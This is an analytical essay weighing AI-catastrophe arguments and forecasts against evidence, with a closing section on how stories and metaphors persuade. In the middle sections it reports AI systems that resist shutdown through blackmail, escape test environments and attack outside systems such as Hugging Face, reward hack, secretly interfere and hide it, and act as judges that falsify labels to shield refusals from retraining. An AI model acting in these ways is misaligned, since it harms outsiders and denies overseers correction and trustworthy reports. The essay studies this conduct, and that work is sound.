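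One defender replied that Sable's leap is about what you would expect if present trends continued, through the same mixture of better methods and more computing power. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also defend having only one AI of Sable's ability. They say in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* that ChatGPT was basically alone in its class when it came out, and that small differences can have very large effects. A nuclear reaction dies out if it produces 0.98 neutrons for each one it uses up, but explodes if it produces 1.02. This shows that some systems have such thresholds, but not that AI does, so Alexander's complaint stands.

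*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the review in The Argument, judges Sable more favourably. The reviewer recommends the book to people who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and agrees with the book that one could. She compares plans to contain a superintelligence to a cookie raid organised by five-year-olds. But, like the Changing Lanes reviewer, she found that the book barely argues that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own; Sable has such goals only because the book's authors gave it some.

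Even AI in Context, which is sympathetic to the Sable scenario, changed the plot for its 40-minute video version. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes. The video makes Sable more like current systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares gave it abilities that today's most powerful models lack, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context thinks models could plausibly gain these abilities within a few years.

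Critics of *AI 2027* concentrated on the forecasting model behind its dates. Part of that model uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then all later doublings, however many there are, fit into

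T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

so a first doubling of five months gives an infinite horizon after 50 months. That date is the same whether today's systems can handle tasks of one minute or one hour. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that a forecast of AI progress should not depend so little on what AI can do now, and that the authors had not justified this curve over others that fit the data.

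It is reasonable to expect some acceleration, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete. Its horizon would therefore have to grow faster than any steady doubling at some point. But this doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or that it should be 10% per doubling.

A team of forecasters from FutureSearch, who worked on the timelines alongside the authors, also expected slower progress. According to the company, they thought that research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention would all cause delays. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them. A year later, the company wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close".

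### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares how fast each measure moved in reality with its pace in the scenario. A score of 1 means that reality kept pace, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The forecasters estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

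| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on several choices. The graders averaged across categories because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. The graders also scored METR's time horizon at 1.04 against a central path from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 against the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

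*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, called the SWE-bench forecast "remarkably close", citing a score of 82% in late September, whereas the graders called progress on the test surprisingly slow. The difference seems to come partly from whether a model may make several attempts and choose the best. It also depends on whether one compares scores or gains. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, so 74.5% is fairly close to the predicted 85%, but it is a gain of only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points.

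*AI 2027* predicts that AI will advance from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, and the advance would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they preferred a later estimate of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They soon revised the pace upward, to about 75% in July 2026 and then, in August, to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how one combines them. Part of the change may come from the list of measures, because in August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one. They also reported a clear miss, since they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects and given priority to acquiring computing power, as it had by then in the scenario.

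In the latest assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. If so, they calculate, AI is accelerating AI research five months ahead of the scenario. In February this had been one of the weakest measures, scoring only 17%, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began, as one of them explained in a comment on Second Thoughts.

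Lifland and his colleagues now all think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. However, the new assessment covers one measure at one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should get shorter but gives such an AI a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

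Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes far shorter tasks there than *AI 2027* projected. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies, so he thinks the gap is widening. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published enough detail, whereas the November update relies mainly on Anthropic. Both findings could be right if the companies differ, or if AI can speed up research a great deal without completing long tasks by itself. For now, it isn't safe to say that *AI 2027* as a whole is either ahead of schedule or badly behind it.

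A forecast should also be compared with rival forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked various groups' predictions for the previous 18 months. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* was too fast as well, since progress moved at 65% or 90% of the pace it predicted, but it may still have been a better guide than a forecast of little change.

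### What the grade says about the ending

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which people survive, and both follow from the same events up to the autumn of 2027. Even if every prediction before that point came true, the likelihood ratio between the endings would be 1, meaning the evidence would not favor either. *AI 2027* includes the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so it never claims that the earlier predictions settle which ending would occur.

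The grades so far can't show that the scenario is more accurate than all of its critics' forecasts. One sceptical reader expected much the same technical progress until the end of 2026 and disagreed with the scenario only from early 2027 onwards. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 therefore count against people who expected progress to stall, but not against this reader.

The pace of AI progress can still affect the risk indirectly. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if superintelligence arrives within a few years, because there would be little time to prepare, and 15% if it arrives later. If she considers the two equally likely, her overall estimate is 22.5%. If a run of accurate forecasts persuades her that an early arrival is 90% likely, her estimate rises to 28.5%. The increase depends on her prior belief that less time means more danger, and her estimate can't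 rise above the 30% she already assigned to an early arrival.

A good record is a reason to trust forecasters, at least on similar questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander points to an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. He thinks a reader who didn't check the date might take it for a slightly garbled history. Some of this could be luck, since many people publish predictions and we remember those who did well. But *AI 2027* was a second test, and Kokotajlo has done reasonably well on it so far. Both tests were mainly about what AI systems could do and how companies would use them. Neither included many forecasts about whether a very capable AI would turn on its makers, so success on them is weak evidence that he is right about that.

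The scenario describes how OpenBrain's AI acquires its drives, but the graders noted that much of this passage was already true when they published it, which made it an easy prediction. A reader of the grading pointed out that claims about alignment are much harder to score than revenue or benchmarks. A company can announce its model is aligned, and until something goes wrong, outsiders have no agreed way to show it isn't.

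Paul Christiano, who compared AI training to animal breeding, now also describes a takeover scenario, but he bases his estimate of the risk on other evidence. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He cites current training methods that reward high scores, models that cheat and deceive people to get them, and fixes that have not yet proved reliable. Whether they find his story far-fetched or gripping, readers still have to judge that evidence, including how far the same behaviour would carry over to much more capable systems.

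## Whether the stories can be tested against real AI systems

Christiano judges the risk of an AI takeover partly from how current models behave. Critics often complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says very little about current models. Barnett and colleagues make this complaint most forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that the book offers an extended metaphor when it should offer a theory that evidence could count against.

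All three are co-founders of Mechanize, a company that sells simulated tasks for training AI models and hopes to eventually automate all work. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would probably put them out of business, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong. That is a good reason to examine how they select their evidence, but not to reject their complaint, which anyone can check by reading the book.

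### A theory that fits everything

Barnett and his colleagues looked for evidence in the chapter that argues for misalignment. They found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens observing Earth and more than 1,400 words about Mink, an invented AI, but "effectively zero empirical research" on whether current training methods give AI systems alien motives.

Barnett and his colleagues want the theory to make predictions about earlier systems as well, though they agree that demanding a misaligned superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They think the theory would most naturally predict that these earlier systems plot to kill everyone. Millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations that training didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch one doing so.

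Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the good behaviour of current models in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train a model until it sounds friendly, so its friendly talk is weak evidence of what is going on inside it. Barnett and his colleagues answer that you could dismiss any good behaviour this way. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence.

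This is a good answer to someone who argues only that hidden motives are possible. But we trust the coworker partly because many people have eaten cookies from coworkers and very few have died from them. We have no comparable record for AI systems that could overpower people.

Barnett and his colleagues use analogies elsewhere too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers get only one try at aligning an AI, because they must do it while the AI is too weak to defeat humanity and can't find out whether they succeeded until it is strong enough. They compare gradual progress to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and his colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether raising them slowly would help. Their counterexample is a genetic engineering programme that makes people smarter over many generations,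 with time to notice problems, but nobody has run such a programme either. They have better evidence from language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

### Arguments without experiments

Several people replied that the demand for experiments is misplaced. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that much of the case for AI risk has to be logical, because there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. The commenter sees enough reason to worry about future models if people can think of a way to deceive the trainers that current models can't yet carry out.

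An argument can be sound without an experiment. If everyone who joins a pyramid scheme has to recruit six more people, the thirteenth round needs over 13 billion new members, which is more than the world's population, so the scheme must collapse before then. That argument needs only arithmetic and the size of the world's population. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a premise about what training does to a model's motives, and people can learn about that only by looking at trained models.

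A second reply is that the absence of plots is weak evidence. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. How weak the evidence is depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to get caught. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that current models have dangerous hidden aims. If the models have such aims, there is a 10% chance that someone would have caught one plotting by now, and if they don't, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. Catching no plot then lowers the estimate only to 28%, whereas catching one would have raised it to 81%. If the chance of catching a misaligned model were 80% instead of 10%, catching no plot would lower the estimate to 8%.

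Yudkowsky and Soares can, without contradiction, treat scheming as strong evidence and friendliness as weak evidence. They can't treat friendliness as no evidence at all, because if catching a plot would support their theory, failing to catch one must count against it at least slightly. They seem to accept this, since they write that a model's friendly talk is "not very much evidence". Researchers can make friendly behavior stronger evidence by designing tests in which a misaligned model would be more likely to reveal itself.

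One reader, in *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, agrees with Barnett and his colleagues that a credible theory should make testable predictions about earlier systems. The reader isn't much reassured by the lack of a single standard argument for catastrophe, because that seems normal in such a young field, but is wary of assigning high probabilities for the same reason.

### What each side should expect to see

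Yudkowsky and Soares propose a test themselves. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI whose odd drives happen to coincide with helping will both behave well in ordinary use. To tell them apart, they say, we have to look at strange and high-pressure situations. Both sides' expectations for today's models are roughly as follows:

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
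| Ordinary use | mostly helpful | mostly helpful |
| Unfamiliar or high-pressure situations | aims that depart from what developers intended | mostly good behaviour, with rare failures |
| Character of the failures | alien | human |
| After developers fix a failure | likely to return in a new form | improvement that lasts |
| Attempts to take over while too weak to succeed | few or none | none |

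The observations that help distinguish the two views are how AI systems behave under pressure, how they fail, and whether fixes last. Good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the absence of takeover attempts by weak models.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of failure that they think fit their theory. These include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and attempted blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that fed their users' delusions. Barnett and his colleagues reply that these are all human kinds of failure, so they think the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

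S.K. answers that Grok began acting like a Nazi after its developers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no person would respond to such an instruction that way. Both descriptions seem right, because what Grok said came from people even though it got there in a way a person wouldn't. The claim that an AI is "alien" is therefore too vague to test unless someone specifies beforehand which failures would count as human.

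Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called alien preferences a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster for everyone who didn't share that person's preferences. This objection makes the human-drives theory much less reassuring, but another participant pointed out that it also replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one.

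Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, gives their theory less support than it may seem to, because researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. A commenter cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards a target but received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Barnett and his colleagues also accept that reward hacking is a real problem. The two sides disagree about whether a system that learns to cheat also picks up worse aims.

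### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same flawed code but the user said it was needed for a security class.

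This is good evidence that training and motives are linked in complicated ways. Experts the researchers surveyed before publication found the result very surprising. The same code had very different effects depending on why the user wanted it.

It also fits the critics' view, because the model behaved like a villain from human fiction, which isn't very alien. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then found patterns inside similar models that corresponded to such a character, and restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples, something breeders and natural selection had no way to do.

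A later Anthropic study looked at models that learned to cheat during training. The Decoder reports that the models showed the least misalignment in other situations when developers encouraged the cheating, and the most when developers warned against it. According to CyberScoop, Claude's original training hadn't clearly labelled such cheating as acceptable, which confused its sense of right and wrong. A developer who gave the obvious warning against cheating would have made things worse, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But once Anthropic understood the problem, it could greatly reduce the misalignment by changing the instructions, a technique it already uses to train Claude.

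ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) describes a more worrying result, which Anthropic reported on 31 August 2026. The company had found faults such as opportunities for cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments it used to train its models. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment, attacked internal systems and other organisations' systems, and altered its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had already released did anything comparable.

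Because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier version, the extra training is the likely cause. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learning to cheat on tasks can lead to a broader willingness to do harm, which the 1998 cyclist example couldn't support. It doesn't show how often normal training has this effect, since Anthropic chose only environments that allowed cheating. Anthropic also says that reward hacking isn't the only possible cause of misalignment.

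### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

Outside simulations, the best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

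*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and looked for ways to cheat. The investigators were two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

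The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it, and that stealing the answers mattered less. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their permitted task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and they were generally inclined to help one another. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

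The developers wanted agents that solved problems, but these agents pursued a passing score. Pursuing a passing score usually leads an agent to solve the problem, but it didn't when the problems had no honest solution. A taste for sweetness that outlives the need for calories follows the same pattern, which in this case occurred in a real system under conditions its developers hadn't planned.

But the incident doesn't support the idea that an AI's aims will be practically impossible to predict. Anyone who knew about reward hacking could have guessed that agents under pressure would target the scorer. The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. Some took a serious risk of failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do.

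The agents were mostly copies of one internal OpenAI model and were exchanging messages, so this should not be counted as 700 separate confirmations. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* mentions that at least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. They inferred the agents' motives largely from written reasoning, which may not show what actually caused a model's behavior.

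One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get. The attack shows that agents can knowingly harm outsiders in pursuit of another goal. The agents attacked Hugging Face for something they thought they could get there and, like the paperclip maximizer, had no hostility toward those they harmed.

### Failures that developers have fixed

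The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's report that its models stopped attempting blackmail in tests after it changed their training. In some simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail engineers in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down or replaced, according to The Insider. Anthropic says it hasn't seen the behaviour in its tests since Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic reports that training on a small set of conversations, in which the model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma, reduced the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour to zero. In the tests the model itself faced the dilemma, so the improvement carried over to a rather different situation. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gives little reason to expect that. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mainly from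 internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the behaviour had a human source, as Barnett and his colleagues claimed.

Some apparent failures may occur because models misunderstand their task. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that AI models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and linked this to Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic AI drives. The Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda investigated and found that the models had mostly been confused about what they were supposed to do.

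The blackmail test was also partly a way of telling a story. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. That doesn't make the results false, but the researchers built the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so the 96% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

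A rate of zero should be treated with similar caution, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is far below 96%, so the training seems to have done more than teach models to spot tests, but it hadn't removed the behaviour completely.

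Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in simulations and found several. In one simulation, a model had to run an experiment on another AI after previously objecting to the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. In another simulation, a company founder wanted help hiding a suspicious payment, and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs. That failure is very different from the ones in the parables, since the model did harm by obeying. The researchers searched deliberately for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenarios as they went, so the figures show only that these failures can occur. They can't be used to rank the models.

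In an August 2026 study, automated AI researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This supports MacAskill's hope that AI systems could help with alignment, and counts somewhat against Bensinger's expectation that they would contribute "basically none". But somebody had to identify the ten failures first, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about complications that nobody notices until an AI is much more capable.

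In September, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", but it was judging its own products. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from those tests. Anthropic has also written that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Even if the rating is accurate, it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect current models to kill everyone.

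Records of what models did are less open to this objection than answers to test questions. After four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had been told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation without internet access. The result suggests that serious incidents are rare, although it relies on one AI to judge the behaviour of others.

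### A reviewer changes his mind

Lynch and his colleagues also ran the grading experiment that partly changed the Changing Lanes reviewer's mind. He had found no proof in the book that a capable AI must come to want things. Their report on the experiment is more specific than his summary.

The researchers used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. A judge model had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour. In another, they said the same about transcripts labelled "compliant".

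Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts when the correct label would discourage refusals, and in 3.3% when the wrong label would discourage them. The percentages the reviewer quoted therefore describe only one model. In the first case, four other Claude models gave the wrong label between 62% and 86% of the time, but GPT-5.5 did so only 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so other companies' models might also give wrong labels if the test involved something else.

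Since only the stated consequences changed, they must have influenced the labels. The judges' aim is less clear. Leniency towards whoever was being graded would produce the same pattern as an attempt to protect refusals of this kind. The written reasoning suggests the second explanation. One judge, for example, cited the risk of pushing future models towards "blindly obeying operators".

This supports the book's claim that training can produce systems that act on preferences of their own. It also matters for safety, because companies use AI judges to train and monitor other models, and a judge that gives false labels to protect a value can hide a problem from the people in charge. But these judges were protecting their opposition to surveillance and cruelty, which many people share and Anthropic encourages, so their behaviour fits the human-drives theory better than the alien one. The behaviour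 was also fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. When they kept the looser definition but let it decline to answer, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts.

The reviewer changed his view about as much as this evidence justifies. He wrote that steering by expected consequences is "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one". A reader told him that the Hugging Face attack was a clearer case of AI systems wanting something, in this case to pass a test. That seems right, because those agents pursued their aim for days, while each judge only chose a label.

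His review also helps show how far the evidence falls short of the claim in the book's title. He reads the book's argument as five claims that must all be true: a superintelligence would have preferences of its own, they would conflict with human values, it would pursue them by eliminating humanity, it would succeed, and people couldn't learn to prevent this by trial and error. The judges and the Hugging Face agents are evidence for the first claim and, to some extent, the second. Attacking a company to pass a test gives slight support to the third, since it shows a willingness to harm others for an unrelated aim. No experiment described here tests whether an AI would have reason to kill everyone or could do it.

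The link about trial and error is the easiest to investigate, and the results so far mostly favour the critics, since developers have repeatedly found and reduced failures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to stop working once an AI is strong enough to resist correction. Researchers can't observe that point in advance, but they can check whether fixes developed on one generation of models still hold in the next, more capable one. The critics would lose their best evidence if failures that developers thought they had removed came back with each gain in capability. If the fixes kept holding, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a stronger reason to expect them to fail once an AI can resist correction.

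## Experiments on how stories and metaphors change beliefs

It may take years to learn whether fixes for today's AI models keep working as models improve. Most people will form a view of the danger before then, partly from stories and comparisons. A common worry is that these persuade people even when the reasoning behind them is unsound. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim, mostly on topics other than AI.

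### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor concern crime. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When the psychologists asked what Addison should do, 74% of the suggestions from the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% from the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools.

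In a second experiment, with 253 people, the reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", and the figures were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". When people thought of a synonym for one of these words and then read a report without either metaphor, the two groups gave almost identical answers, so having the word in mind wasn't enough to produce the difference.

The metaphor's position also mattered. When it opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose to look further into policing or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, it made no reliable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. If that also holds for books, a parable at the start of a chapter, where Yudkowsky and Soares put theirs, will influence readers more than one at the end.

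Only 3% of the students in the original experiment picked the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most. The great majority picked the statistics, which were the same for everyone.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments based on a later version of the study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), in which people chose from a list of policies. The new experiments added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and two of them also recorded people's preferences before they read anything. The metaphors had no effect, even in the largest experiment, with 1,026 people. In the two experiments that recorded earlier preferences, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement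 whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to understand one of the listed policies differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated neighbourhood watch programmes 59 on average in 2011 but 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted these programmes as reform and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor had seemed to make people more likely to choose enforcement. This is weak evidence for an effect, because the direction depends on how researchers classify one answer, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people.

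Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the ambiguous policy. The 521 participants chose between more street patrols and education reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. This 7.6-point gap is less than half the original 18 points. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party, but in this experiment party made the bigger difference, with Republicans and Democrats 22 points apart.

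*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* found the metaphor effect when people proposed their own solutions. A metaphor can probably shift some opinions a little, but these results give no reason to think that calling AI an alien or a golden retriever changes many minds by itself.

### Absorption and false facts

A parable gives readers more to become absorbed in than a single word does. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation" and define it as a combination of mental imagery, emotion and focused attention. In one experiment, 97 people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs matched the story, including beliefs about how common such attacks are. Among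 69 people in another experiment, those who were more absorbed found fewer false notes in the text.

These correlations may exist because people who already held the beliefs found the story more absorbing. But Green and Brock also gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs matched the story less closely. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made little difference.

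*Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined the results of many such studies. Across 37 studies with 7,376 people, the correlation between exposure to a story and holding beliefs that matched it was 0.17, a small effect. If you picked one person who had read the story and one who hadn't, the reader would hold the belief more strongly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Fictional stories were about as persuasive as factual ones.

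*The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence* (Zebregs et al., 2015) combined 15 studies that compared statistics with stories in health messages. Statistics had a larger effect on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a larger effect on their intentions. If the same is true of arguments about AI, a parable may be better at getting people to act on a belief than at convincing them of it.

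Fiction can also teach people things that are plainly false. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues had people read short stories containing general-knowledge errors, on the level of calling the Atlantic the largest ocean. People repeated some of these errors on a later quiz, and often believed they had known them before the experiment. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning readers about possible errors didn't reduce this effect. Having readers press a key whenever they spotted an error reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

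This makes it doubtful that Yudkowsky and Soares protect readers much by reminding them that a parable never happened. But the errors in Marsh's stories were incidental details that readers had little reason to question, so the results apply better to a parable's background details than to its moral, which readers are most likely to argue with. For instance, someone who reads the story of Sable might come away believing that AI models are known to become much smarter when they run on more processors at once, which Yudkowsky and Soares invented for the plot.

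### Messages about AI

Some critics worry mainly that stories of catastrophe distract people from the harms AI causes today. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books such as Bostrom's make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter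 of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop caring about bias. But on rating scales like these, a person can report more worry about everything at once. Newspapers and parliaments have limited time, so stories of catastrophe could still crowd out other subjects.

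Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied wording more directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 people in the United States. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Across 13 measures of opinion about AI, the human-like wording had no clear effect, and for 12 of them the evidence favoured little or no difference. The result may depend on what researchers ask, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that descriptions of language models affected what people thought the models' minds were like.

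Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the belief in the survey closest to the case for catastrophe. The excerpts compared AI with nuclear weapons but also contained arguments and information, so the results don't show which of these changed people's views.

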